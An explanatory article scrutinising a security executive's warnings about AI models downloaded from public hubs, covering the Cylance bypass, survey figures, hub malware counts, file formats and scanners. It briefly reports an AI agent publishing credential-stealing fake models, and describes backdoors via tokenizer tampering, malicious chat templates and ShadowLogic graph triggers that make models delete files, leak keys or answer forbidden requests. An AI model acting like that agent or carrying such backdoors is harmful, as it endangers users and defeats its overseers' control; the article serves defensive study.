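# Malcolm Harkins on the Risks of AI Models Downloaded from Public Repositories

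## Who Malcolm Harkins is and why he wants downloaded models checked

Malcolm Harkins is the chief security and trust officer of HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells security software for artificial intelligence. He previously ran security at the chipmaker Intel and at Cylance, an antivirus company. He argues that organisations take AI models from public websites and build important systems on them with fewer checks than they give an email attachment. In his view, an attacker who tampers with such a model can harm the business that relies on it or get into the rest of its network.

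### Models, weights and hubs

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many rounds until the model's outputs fit the examples in its training data. Training a large model takes expensive chips, a great deal of data and specialist staff, so most companies start from a pretrained model, one that someone else has trained. They either use it unchanged or train it a little further on their own data.

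Many of these models come from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download them. Hugging Face is the best known. Ian Swanson said on a podcast by the security company Palo Alto Networks that the site hosts more than two million models.

A downloaded model is one or more files containing mostly weights, plus a description of how to assemble them into a working model. Some file formats can also carry program code that runs as soon as a computer loads the file, so an attacker can hide malicious code there. An attacker can also alter the model itself to create a backdoor, a hidden change that makes it misbehave when its input contains a chosen trigger. Harkins describes an image classifier that labels a German shepherd a Pomeranian, and a video system that stops recognising a person who holds up a particular mug. He asks his listeners to imagine the video system at a border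 crossing.

### From Intel to HiddenLayer

Harkins spent 24 years at Intel, the first ten in business and finance. He moved into security in late 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda computer worms and the September 11 attacks, and eventually became chief security and privacy officer. He gave this account in March 2025 on a podcast by ReversingLabs (2025), which sells software security tools. He said his aim at Intel was to prevent any "material or significant event". In accounting and securities law, "material" means large enough to matter to investors. When intruders got into Intel's systems, he reported it to the company's general counsel, and Intel disclosed the incident in its financial statements in February 2010.

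He then spent four or five years at Cylance and left a few months after BlackBerry bought it in 2019. He advised HiddenLayer's founders from the start and joined the company in October 2023. HiddenLayer (2023) listed "peer outreach to evangelize best practices for mitigating AI risk" among his duties when it announced the appointment, so persuading other security chiefs is part of his job. He also sits on the governing board of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body that writes AI security guidance, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Malcolm Harkins*.

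HiddenLayer sells a model scanner, which inspects model files for malicious code or signs of tampering before use. It also sells software that monitors models while they run, and automated tests that attack a customer's own models to find weaknesses. HiddenLayer (2026) announced in September that it had raised $100 million from investors led by Delta-v Capital. This brought its total funding to more than $155 million, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. The company makes money when organisations agree with Harkins' central claim that their existing security tools cannot protect AI.

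### The Cylance bypass

Cylance's antivirus product used a neural network to check whether programs were malicious before they ran, and the company marketed this as an advance on older methods. BlackBerry's post *How Traditional Controls Fail Where Learning Systems Succeed* (2017) urged businesses to move from traditional antivirus to systems that learn.

According to Harkins, outsiders probed the model in the summer of 2019, shortly after he left. They inferred its weights from its responses, did some reverse engineering, and published a "universal bypass" under the title "Cylance, I Kill You". HiddenLayer's future founders, who were then on Cylance's threat research and data science team, spent months repairing the damage. Customers lost trust in BlackBerry, and some did not renew. HiddenLayer credits Chris Sestito, now its chief executive, with leading the response.

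The outsiders were researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian firm, who noticed that the model had a strong bias in favour of one video game. They copied text strings from the game's main program and added them to the end of malicious files, which the model then scored as harmless. According to their summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the trick worked on all of the ten leading pieces of malware for May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. One of the researchers told a reporter that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post together took about a week (SearchSecurity, *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

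Harkins' version is a little more dramatic than this. Skylight's summary describes a study of the product's engine and the features it extracts from files, but does not mention recovering weights. SC Media noted that Cylance disputed the phrase "universal bypass", which Harkins, its former security chief, now uses freely. Cylance's own tests put the bypass's success rate at 50 per cent, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability-reporting centre with no product at stake. Cylance issued a patch within three days, but the centre doubted that it would stop similar tricks and expected no easy solution, so months of further work are plausible.

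The episode changed what Harkins considered a reasonable precaution. He and his colleagues had known that ordinary security tools did not directly protect the model, but they had relied on testing and validation, partly because nobody was attacking such models in practice. When somebody did, nothing Cylance had in place monitored the model for manipulation. Cylance's repairs support his view to some extent. Its engineers added checks for manipulated input, adjusted the model to detect when a few features outweighed the rest, and removed the features most open to tampering. All of these changed the model or the software that feeds it, and a better firewall would not have helped.

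But this was an attack on a deployed model, not a poisoned download. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies the case as an adversarial example, meaning an input crafted to fool a model, and places it at the deployment stage. Cylance had built the model itself, and the attackers altered only the files it was judging, so a scan of the model for tampering would have found nothing. The case therefore supports Harkins' view that models need protection of their own, but gives much less support to his view that downloaded models need checking. He also tends to leave out one lesson of the case, that signatures and rules could catch what a fooled model let through. The CERT Coordination Center therefore advised security companies to keep using these older methods alongside machine learning.

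### The argument about downloads

Harkins bases his argument on the value companies get from AI models. "If I'm getting material benefit and it's compromised, it's material risk", he told ReversingLabs. Whether a risk is material matters legally for companies listed in the United States, because the Securities and Exchange Commission requires them to disclose material risks and incidents to investors. To show that companies benefit materially from AI models, he cites a HiddenLayer survey in which managers described their models as critical to the business. By July 2025 he had extended the argument to models that are unprotected but not necessarily compromised. In an interview by Goodchild (2025) in *Cyber Means Business*, he said that if a company earns more or spends less because of AI models and leaves them unprotected, the risk to the business is "just as material".

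The earlier wording is sounder. A model's benefit to a company roughly indicates how much the company could lose, but not how likely the loss is. Even the size of the loss depends on whether the company can carry on without the model. Harkins' own career includes a counterexample. In 2010 a faulty update from the antivirus maker McAfee disabled 26,562 of Intel's computers in seconds, about a quarter of those its office workers used. Harkins says Intel suffered no material harm because he had planned for that kind of failure. He does not think companies should try to remove every risk, but he wants managers to weigh the risk of a model as they would any other. He once ran credit operations for a department store chain that deliberately accepted bad debt of 2 per cent, half of it fraud, because that level was the most profitable.

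The comparison with email attachments comes from a dispute he recounted on the same podcast. A fellow security chief, who was apparently considering HiddenLayer's products, saw no need for special protection because his company used its models only internally. Harkins asked whether the company gave extra protection to its sensitive databases and factory control systems. It did, although both sat on the internal network behind the same firewalls as everything else. Harkins then asked where the model had come from, and the security chief said it came from a public repository. The company had never scanned it, although, as Harkins pointed out, a PDF passes through perhaps half a dozen scans before anyone opens it: at the gateway, on the network, on the user's machine and again just before it runs.

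Harkins was worried about lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one compromised computer to reach others. If a model file contains malicious code, the code runs on the machine that loads it, with whatever access that machine has. This can happen even if outsiders cannot reach the model, because the company itself brought the code in. The value of the model hardly matters either. Harkins says that even a low-risk model could give an attacker a long-term foothold, and an experiment that an employee loads once and forgets would serve as well as a system that earns revenue. This reason for checking downloads is simpler than his argument from material benefit and does not depend on it.

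The half-dozen scans are a figure Harkins gave in conversation, and he offers no measurement of how many companies scan their models. The number of scans is also a poor guide to safety. A model file crosses the same network as a PDF and lands on a machine with the same antivirus software, so some of those tools may well examine it. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that they would miss what is inside. He says flatly that existing scanners "don't work for that" because nobody built them to read model files, and if he is right, scanning a model repeatedly with them would be no better than not scanning it.

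In its guide *Securing Your AI*, HiddenLayer asks security chiefs to record the source, version and use of every pretrained model, verify that nobody has tampered with it, and watch network traffic for unauthorised downloads. Harkins signed the foreword, which discusses the risks of AI in general and does not mention downloads.

### The control matrix

To show that existing tools fall short, Harkins made a spreadsheet that checks common security controls against known attacks on AI. The fullest description is in Chickowski's January 2025 article *AI is a double-edged sword*, which is based on an interview with Harkins. The spreadsheet covers nine types of attack, in three groups, and more than two dozen controls, including malware scanners and tools that test software for flaws.

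| Group | Attacks listed | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to the model | Data poisoning, model evasion, model theft | Corrupts the training data, crafts inputs that the model misjudges, or copies the model |
| Malicious input | Prompt injection, code injection | Slips instructions or code into the material a model receives |
| Threats to the AI supply chain | Code execution, malware delivery, lateral movement | Hides code in a model file or related component and spreads from there |

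The Cylance bypass belongs in the first row, as a case of evasion, and tampered downloads belong mostly in the third. Harkins coloured each cell red if the control could not manage the attack, yellow if it gave indirect or partial protection, and green if it was good enough. No cell was green. On the podcast he described the result as "a sea of red with a little bit of yellow", and gave the example of the web application firewall, which filters traffic to websites. Some makers have extended their firewalls to catch simple prompt injections, but he expects more carefully written ones to get through.

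Harkins does not appear to have published the spreadsheet, so outsiders cannot check its cells. Even the list of attacks is incomplete, because Chickowski's article gives prompt injection twice and leaves the ninth attack unnamed. A bigger problem is that the meaning of green changes between sources. In Chickowski's article it means that a control is sufficient, but in the ReversingLabs interview it means that the control was "designed to control for the risk". Under the second definition, the absence of green is almost inevitable, since engineers designed most of these tools before anyone was thinking about attacks on AI models, but a tool can still work against a threat its designers never considered.

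This matters most for the supply chain row. Lateral movement is an old problem, and companies divide their networks into segments largely to contain it. RAND, the policy research institute, lists firewalls, gateways and network segmentation among the protections relevant to AI supply chain attacks. These protections may not be sufficient, and yellow may be the right colour, but a reader would want to see the reasoning. A comparable grid, the AI Defense Matrix, is publicly available. Sounil Yu, who devised an earlier chart for sorting security products, built it with a colleague, and SANS, a security training organisation, describes it as a free framework for finding gaps in defences. For the platforms that run AI, it lists generic methods for recovery and incident response, and specialised verification for when a computer loads a model. The matrix does not grade defences, so it cannot confirm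 or refute Harkins' colours, but its use of generic methods suggests that ordinary tools have more to contribute than his mostly red chart implies.

Harkins says much the same in his longer writing. *Traditional Cybersecurity Controls DO NOT STOP Attacks Against AI* (Harkins, 2024), a November article for the RSA Conference, is milder than its title. In one section he explains why traditional controls are necessary, and he calls firewalls, access control, encryption and monitoring "essential as a first line of defense". He objects that they do not cover attacks aimed at the model itself. He lists poisoned training data, deceptive inputs, stolen models and the recovery of private training data from a model's outputs. He does not mention malicious code in downloaded models, which became prominent in his interviews a few months later.

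The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2025) has taken the harder line, writing in a summary of its guidance that "traditional security controls cannot protect AI systems". This is weak corroboration, because Harkins helps to govern the coalition and its members include security vendors.

### Attacks that nobody sees

Many security chiefs have told Harkins that they give AI threats a low priority because they rarely see any attacks. He grants that this is partly reasonable, and that no headline has yet described a business crippled through its AI. But he argues that "the absence of evidence doesn't prove the evidence of absence". He told Chickowski that a company that keeps no logs designed for AI models cannot know whether an attack took place. He compares this to the network intrusions of ten or fifteen years ago, when attackers went unnoticed for hundreds of days because antivirus software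 and other scanners were poor. Better tools cut that time, but he expects the same long delays to return with AI.

This is a good reason to install monitoring, but it isn't evidence that attacks are common, because a company without sensors would see no attacks whether or not they were happening. The reply is also stronger for attacks that may leave no trace an ordinary tool would flag, such as copying a model by sending it questions or slipping a file past it, as Skylight did. Malicious code from a model file is easier to detect once it contacts outside servers or breaks into neighbouring machines, because companies already run tools that look for that. Those tools could still miss it, but the lack of sightings is somewhat better evidence that tampered downloads are rare than Harkins allows.

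## How often downloaded models cause security breaches

Most of the numbers Harkins uses come from HiddenLayer's annual survey of managers. In March 2025 he told ReversingLabs that 76 per cent of respondents had already had an AI-related security incident, and that 45 per cent of "those incidents" came from malware in models downloaded from public repositories. Together, these figures would mean that about a third of the companies had suffered an attack through a downloaded model. Researchers who scan Hugging Face find far fewer malicious models than this would suggest, roughly one in every few thousand, and only a handful of those look like real attacks.

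### HiddenLayer's surveys

For its first survey, HiddenLayer (2024) questioned 150 leaders in IT security and data science, and 77 per cent said they had identified a breach of their AI in the past year. HiddenLayer surveyed 250 IT leaders for its next report, announced in March 2025 in a press release misdated 2024. Harkins described these respondents as directors or above, and Pearcy (2025) wrote in *Top 5 AI Threat Vectors in 2025*, a post on the company's website, that they were responsible for securing or developing AI. HiddenLayer (2026) again surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, but the web page for that report, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (HiddenLayer, 2026), credits "500+ security professionals". Adding two years' respondents would give 500, but HiddenLayer does not explain the number.

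HiddenLayer's announcements and download pages leave out most of what a reader would need to judge the results, including how the company found its respondents, how many people declined, how large the respondents' companies were, and how the questions defined a breach. Other security surveys publish more detail. According to the Business Wire announcement of the 2026 Cyberthreat Defense Report, IT security staff at organisations with at least 500 employees in six regions answered 27 questions in November and December 2025.

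The reported frequency of breaches depends most on what counts as a breach. Harkins spoke of "some level" of incident and included attempts at manipulation when describing the chatbot incidents. If a failed attempt counts, almost any company with a public chatbot has had a breach. The frequency also depends on who answered the survey, because managers who already worry about attacks on AI may be more willing to respond.

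HiddenLayer's comparisons between years are also unreliable. Its 2025 release gives the previous year's breach figure as 67 per cent, although the company had originally announced 77 per cent. Perhaps the lower number covers only respondents who were certain, but the release doesn't explain the change. HiddenLayer also reported in 2025 that 72 per cent of IT leaders saw shadow AI (AI that employees use without approval) as a major risk. A year later it gave the 2025 figure as 61 per cent, which matches the 2024 survey, and announced a 15-point rise.

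### What the 45 per cent means

Pearcy reports that 97 per cent of respondents to the 2025 survey used models from public repositories and 49 per cent scanned them before deployment. Harkins complains that companies do not scan what they download, but by his own company's count about half do. HiddenLayer does not say whether an ordinary antivirus check counts as a scan. Pearcy's examples of public repositories include Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, AWS and Azure, as well as Hugging Face, so the 97 per cent figure covers a broader group than it might seem to.

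Harkins' figure is 76 per cent, but the published figure is 74 per cent, the share of organisations that definitely knew they had had an AI breach in 2024. In the same release, 76 per cent is the share of organisations with an internal debate about which team should control AI security, so he probably mixed up the two results.

The slip makes little difference to the arithmetic. Seventy-six per cent of 250 is 190 organisations, and 45 per cent of 190 is about 86, or 34 per cent of the whole sample. The published 74 per cent gives 185 organisations and about 83. Both calculations assume that the 45 per cent is a share of the organisations that had a breach. But later in the interview Harkins spoke of "45 percent of people", which would mean about 113 of the 250. Pearcy writes "45% of breaches", which can't be converted into a number of organisations because one organisation may have had several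 breaches.

Besides the 45 per cent for malware in public models, HiddenLayer reported 33 per cent for chatbots and 21 per cent for third-party applications. These add up to 99 per cent, which is consistent with each affected organisation naming a single source, so about 83 is a reasonable estimate. However, the total would also be roughly 100 per cent if the figures were shares of all breaches.

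Another result from the same survey makes the breach figure harder to accept. Only 32 per cent of respondents used a technology solution to protect their AI, so at least 42 per cent of the sample, about 105 organisations, were certain they had had a breach but did not use such a tool. Harkins says that companies without these tools cannot see attacks on their models. Either many of these respondents had no good grounds for certainty, or ordinary tools and staff can detect more than he allows.

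### The 2026 survey

A year later, 35 per cent of respondents named malware in "public model and code repositories" as a source of AI breaches, still the most common answer. Of those surveyed, 93 per cent still relied on open repositories. Thirty-one per cent did not know whether they had experienced an AI breach in the past 12 months, a figure HiddenLayer mistakenly calls "over a third".

The 45 per cent figure from 2025 and the 35 per cent figure from 2026 are not directly comparable. The first covers attacks through downloaded models only, while the second also covers code repositories, where attackers were planting malware long before anyone shared AI models. Respondents should have chosen the wider category more often, so the share for models alone may have fallen by more than ten points. However, HiddenLayer now attributes one breach in eight to AI agents, which are not among the sources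 in its 2025 release. If respondents could choose only one source, adding this option would have reduced the shares of the others even if nothing else had changed.

Chance could also explain much of the difference. If about 180 organisations answered the question each year, two random samples of that size would differ by ten points or more about one time in twenty, even if nothing had really changed. HiddenLayer has not shown that its samples were random, which weakens the comparison further.

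The 31 per cent figure gives some support to Harkins' argument about unseen attacks. But according to Pearcy, 98 per cent in the previous survey believed they had probably had a breach. Companies are unlikely to have become so much less sure in a year, and a change in the question seems a better explanation.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Researchers can count bad files directly, but they do not all count the same thing. An unsafe file could run code when a computer loads it. Many legitimate models are unsafe in this sense because their makers saved them in pickle, a Python format that allows such code. A malicious file contains code intended to do harm. Even a malicious file causes no breach until someone loads it and its code reaches data or systems that it should not.

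*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports the newest count, from November. Ali and Case ran models on isolated machines and monitored their behavior. They found 41 malicious models among 105,000 that users had uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and none among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other hubs.

Ali and Case classify only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it, and was downloaded 108 times in the three days before they caught it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. By August 19 they had found two more real-world cases, and one was downloaded 126 times within an hour of its upload. Downloads that fast probably come mostly from automated systems that copy new files, so the count is a poor measure of the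 number of victims.

In June 2026, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues reported a similar rate in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. They collected 88,789 model files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025 and loaded the 77,974 that didn't need extra software. Their system flagged 23 files, and a manual check confirmed that all were malicious. An older count comes from MalHug, a detection system that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024.

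| Count | Models or files examined | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case, to August 19, 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,130 |
| Ali and Case, March 25 to May 5, 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,560 |
| Digregorio and colleagues, repositories last updated in 2025 | 77,974 | 23 | 1 in 3,390 |
| MalHug (2024), as cited by Ali and Case | more than 705,000 | 91 | 1 in 7,750 |

The rates rise over time, but the teams used different methods and selected different files, so the increase is not evidence that hubs are getting worse. The true rates are probably somewhat higher. In a subset of 10,000 models, Ali and Case checked by hand everything that four other scanners had flagged. They confirmed eight malicious models, and their own system had caught five of them.

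Researchers also disagree about which models count as malicious. Both teams used a test set of 84 supposedly malicious models, many of which look like demonstrations. Some only print a message, and one writes a file called "YOUAREHACKED.txt". Digregorio and colleagues reclassified 21 of the models as harmless because they did nothing to the computer. That decision alone raised the share of harmless files that ModelScan, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, wrongly flagged from 6.3 to 12.7 per cent.

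Malicious models are so rare that even a modest false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. In the 10,000-model check, the four scanners together wrongly flagged less than 6 per cent of the harmless models, but these made up 557 of the 565 models flagged, or nearly 99 per cent.

The rate also depends heavily on which models a researcher tests. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless models in Ali and Case's comparison. In *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), it wrongly flagged 177 of 706, or 25.1 per cent. These were harder cases, because Hugging Face either had no scan result for them or had already marked them "unsafe".

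Qin and colleagues also examined the models that companies are most likely to use, those in recent Hugging Face repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found scan results for 8,859 pickle files. Hugging Face had marked about a third of these "caution" and only 21 "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues treat all 21 as harmless. Counting every warning would therefore give about 3,000 risky files in popular repositories, none of them a confirmed attack.

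A rough calculation shows how badly these counts fit the survey. In 2024 HiddenLayer reported that companies had an average of 1,689 AI models in production. Suppose that a company picked every one of them at random from the 105,000 uploads that Ali and Case scanned. Its chance of getting at least one of the 41 malicious models would be

1 − (1 − 41/105,000)^1,689 ≈ 48 per cent.

For the two real-world malware samples alone, the chance would be about 3 per cent. Both results err in Harkins's favour, because companies build some models themselves and mostly download well-known ones. It is therefore hard to believe that a third of companies had a real breach through a downloaded model in a single year. More likely, many respondents counted blocked downloads, harmless test files or false alarms.

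The hub counts leave out files that attackers send directly to a victim and files that Hugging Face removed before the researchers looked. They also cover only code that attacks the computer, so they would not include a backdoor in the weights, like the one that makes a model label a German shepherd as a Pomeranian.

### Breaches that companies do not report

Harkins also attributes the lack of known cases to companies keeping them quiet. In the 2025 survey, 45 per cent of organisations had chosen not to report an AI breach because they feared for their reputation. (This figure is separate from the 45 per cent for malware in models.) In 2026, 53 per cent admitted withholding a report for fear of a backlash, although 85 per cent wanted disclosure to be mandatory. Harkins called the 2025 result "startling" but accepted that some of the incidents may not have needed public disclosure.

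The 53 per cent figure is difficult to interpret. If it is a share of all 250 respondents, about 132 organisations withheld news of a breach. Only about 172 knew whether they had had a breach in the past year, and some of those presumably had not. More than three-quarters of the affected companies would therefore have not disclosed a breach, unless respondents were also thinking of earlier years. HiddenLayer also does not say whom they failed to tell, and hiding a breach from a regulator is much more serious than not announcing it publicly.

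Companies are secretive about other breaches too. In a 2025 survey by the security company VikingCloud, 48 per cent of cybersecurity leaders had withheld breach information from their boards, according to ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Breaches Go Unreported as AI-Driven Threats Surge, 2025 Report Finds* (2025). Some attacks through downloaded models have probably gone unreported for the same reasons, but the survey does not show how many.

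Harkins would like a cybersecurity law that resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The act makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' financial reports. Harkins handled Sarbanes-Oxley compliance for Intel's systems. Under his version, a company would attest to its "state of controls" for the technology it makes and uses, and declare that it was doing its best to prevent material harm to shareholders, customers and possibly society. He did not tell ReversingLabs who should sign or what the penalty for a false statement should be.

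Harkins expects this to change behaviour because companies now tend to weigh the risk to themselves and neglect the risk to others. His example is Ford, which went on selling the Pinto for several years. A manager who had to sign for a company's technology would have a reason to ask where its models came from.

An attestation describes a company's precautions rather than its incidents, so it would not show how often downloaded models cause breaches. Incident disclosures could, but only if companies reported which model file was involved, where it came from, whether its code ran and what the intruder reached. The existing disclosure rules for listed companies apply only to material incidents, so they would not cover an infected model that a security team removed from one laptop. A company also cannot disclose a breach it has not detected. Attestation might help with detection, since a manager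 who has to sign for the company's controls is more likely to pay for monitoring.

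## Checking model files before they are loaded

Harkins advises companies that download a model to "make sure you scan the damn thing". He told ReversingLabs that HiddenLayer's scanner looks for malicious code and for "malicious callouts", which are connections that code in the file makes to an outside server. He compares the scanner to the tools companies already use to find weaknesses in their software.

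A clean scan means only that the scanner found none of the things it looks for. A model usually comes with several other files, and an attacker can tamper with any of them. A fuller check covers the file format, any code inside the model file, the accompanying files and the model's behaviour when it runs.

### File format

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. According to Hugging Face's user guide *Pickle Scanning*, some of these instructions make Python look up a function by name and run it. Developers need this to restore complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer. Python will then run it while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. Pickle is common largely because it has long been the default format of PyTorch, one of the main toolkits for building models.

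Safetensors has no such instructions. The file starts with a header that lists the size and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The loading software copies them into memory and has nothing to execute. It also rejects a file if the listed blocks do not fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot attach a program to the end, as Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

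Checking the format takes seconds, and switching to safetensors prevents this kind of attack. But the format does not show whether a particular pickle file is malicious. Other formats are risky too. Models built with the toolkit Keras, for example, can include a type of layer that runs code, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Because a repository may offer the same model in two formats, a team also has to make sure its software loads the safe one.

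Paul Roberts, who hosted the ReversingLabs interview, brought up the pickle format, saying that it is still hugely popular even though Hugging Face openly discourages it. He asked how the industry could avoid repeating old mistakes. Harkins answered that the outcome depends on the skill of the security and data science teams and on the accountability of managers. He did not call for a ban on pickle. He then criticised the goals companies set for security, such as complying with a standard or reaching a "maturity level of 3.2", and recommended the goal he had set at Intel.

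This management advice is sensible, but it omits the easiest fix. A company could require staff to load only safetensors files unless a named manager approves an exception. That rule would fit well with Harkins' views on accountability.

Hugging Face considered banning pickle but decided against it. Many people use pickle for tests and other low-risk work, and prefer it because it is familiar and easy. For the time being, Hugging Face chose a "middle ground" of documenting the risks and scanning the files.

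### Code inside the file

A scanner can read the instructions in a pickle file without running them. Hugging Face's PickleScan lists the functions the file would call and highlights suspicious ones. It uses a list of functions known to be dangerous, according to a ReversingLabs researcher quoted by CyberScoop, so it can miss dangerous functions that aren't on the list. The alternative is to list the permitted functions and flag everything else, which Hugging Face's guide also suggests as a possibility. This catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. According to *nullifAI*, a case note from the open-source software foundation CNCF, researchers in 2025 found malicious models that had passed Hugging Face's scanner, which Hugging Face then updated.

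JFrog, a software security company, also examines what the code would do, to raise fewer false alarms. False alarms are a nuisance for publishers too. In a Hugging Face forum post, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the publisher of a model that rates the severity of software flaws asked how to challenge an "unsafe" warning on the model.

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time the repository changes, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. If a scan marks any file as unsafe, visitors see a warning. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so the lack of a warning does not mean the file passed. Hugging Face also works with JFrog and Protect AI, which run their own scanners on the hub. Since October 2025, it has also displayed results from VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines (VirusTotal, 2025).

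A public model on Hugging Face may go through about as many scans as the PDF in Harkins' comparison, but the scans run on the hub rather than inside the company downloading it. An employee who downloads the model with a script may never see the scan results. Hugging Face calls its pickle scan "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user.

### Accompanying files

In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face. Its description was copied nearly word for word from that of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script ran dummy code to look like an ordinary model loader, then fetched a command from a public website and ran it without the user seeing. On Windows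 machines this led, through several more steps, to a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic sign-ups. The number of real victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with almost the same script, uploaded under another account about two weeks earlier.

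Scanning only the weights would have missed this attack, because the malicious code was in a script stored with them. Even if the weights had been a perfect copy of OpenAI's, stored as safetensors, the script would still have stolen the passwords. A scanner that read every file might have noticed the hidden command, but it could not have examined the password stealer, which was on an outside server. The attacker could also change the command without touching the repository, so a correct scan result could go out of date. The easiest warning sign to spot was that the publisher was not OpenAI.

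A malicious model repository doesn't need to contain weights. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), ThreatRoundup's summary of research by JFrog, reports that an AI agent published a fake Llama model on Hugging Face on November 24, 2026, with files that stole login details. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

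One of the agent's methods relied on a setting in the loading software that allows a repository to supply its own Python code. Companies can leave this setting off, but they should not rely completely on that precaution. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository run code despite such a safeguard.

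Language models also come with a chat template, a short script that formats a conversation as text for the model. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format that people often use to run language models on their own computers. The attackers' templates added instructions that the user never saw. In one campaign, the template made the model open each answer with a command for the user to run, and the command started a program hidden in the model file. Hugging Face has since blocked the five models, according to *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026).

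Unlike GGUF, safetensors does not allow extra data at the end of a file, which protects models from the hidden program. It does not protect them from a changed template, because models stored as safetensors use the same kind of template in a separate file. A reviewer can read the template or compare it with the original publisher's, and should do so again after every update, because the attackers in that campaign uploaded their models first and changed the templates later.

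The tokenizer is even easier to overlook. A language model works with numbered fragments of text, called tokens, and the tokenizer converts between the numbers and the text. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a HiddenLayer research post, Divyanshu (2026) changed single entries in the tokenizer of Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The model produced the same numbers as before, but the tokenizer converted some of them into different text. In one test, a request to list the files in a folder turned into a command to delete a file. In another, the model sent secret keys to an outside server whenever it used a tool.

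The weights do not change, so a scan of them finds nothing. The attack works on models in safetensors, GGUF and ONNX, a format for moving models between toolkits. It also survives fine-tuning, further training many companies do on their own data, because fine-tuning does not rebuild the tokenizer's vocabulary. ControlPlane, a security consultancy, wrote in 2026, citing HiddenLayer, that no public automated scanner for such changes existed.

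Divyanshu demonstrated an attack that alters an entry in a model's tokenizer file, but does not report anyone using it against a real victim. Divyanshu recommends integrity checks, and NVIDIA, whose security testers describe the same weakness, recommends version control and audits. In many cases, a team can detect the change by comparing the tokenizer file with the original publisher's copy and asking for an explanation of any difference. This fails only if the original is itself malicious or the team cannot find it. Even then, a test that records the model's commands has a good chance of exposing the change, because the altered entry takes effect every time the model produces the corresponding token.

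### Behaviour

Harkins' German shepherd example comes from an experiment at HiddenLayer. In *ShadowLogic*, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) altered ResNet, a widely used image classifier, without retraining it. They changed its computational graph, which lists the operations a model performs on its input, in order. The operations they added checked for a trigger and, if it was present, replaced the model's normal answer.

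In the first version, the trigger was a red square in the corner of the picture, which made the model label everything from a Yorkshire terrier to a parachute as a tench, a kind of fish. The second version changed every answer of "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian" and did not change the answers for the other test pictures.

Harkins told ReversingLabs that the researcher could insert such backdoors "in undetectable ways", but his own example would be fairly easy to detect. The trigger is the German shepherd itself, so anyone who tested the model on ordinary pictures of the breed would see it fail every time. A test with enough pictures of people drinking coffee would also expose his other example, an altered video system that stopped reporting a person whenever a person and a cup appeared together. The red square is much harder to find because a tester would have no reason to try it. The same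 is true of the secret phrase that Wickens and colleagues used as the trigger in Phi-3, a small language model.

A safe file format does not remove this kind of backdoor. Safetensors protects a computer from code that runs during loading, but the added operations are ordinary arithmetic that takes effect when the model processes an input. ONNX and several other formats store the graph in the model file, and a tool that converts a model between these formats translates the added operations along with the legitimate ones. HiddenLayer wrote in a 2025 follow-up that a compromised model stays compromised "across conversions and modifications".

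That claim is a little too broad, because safetensors doesn't store a model's computational graph. If a company copied only the original weights into a clean version of ResNet from a trusted source, any operations an attacker had added to the graph should be gone. But attackers can also train a backdoor into the weights, and safetensors would preserve those weights exactly.

An inspector can compare a model's graph with the published design and look for extra operations. This is harder if the attacker has disguised the extra operations, as Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring did in Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 for their conference paper *ShadowLogic* (2025). Their backdoor made the models answer forbidden requests more than 60 per cent of the time.

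People at HiddenLayer made all of these graph backdoors as demonstrations, and none of the three publications describes one in a real attack. However, attackers do hide ordinary malicious code in model files. Wickens and colleagues note that attackers had already used such code to take control of computers, and Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes malicious PyTorch files on Hugging Face that ran commands when someone loaded them. A company that has to choose between the two threats should therefore address malicious code first.

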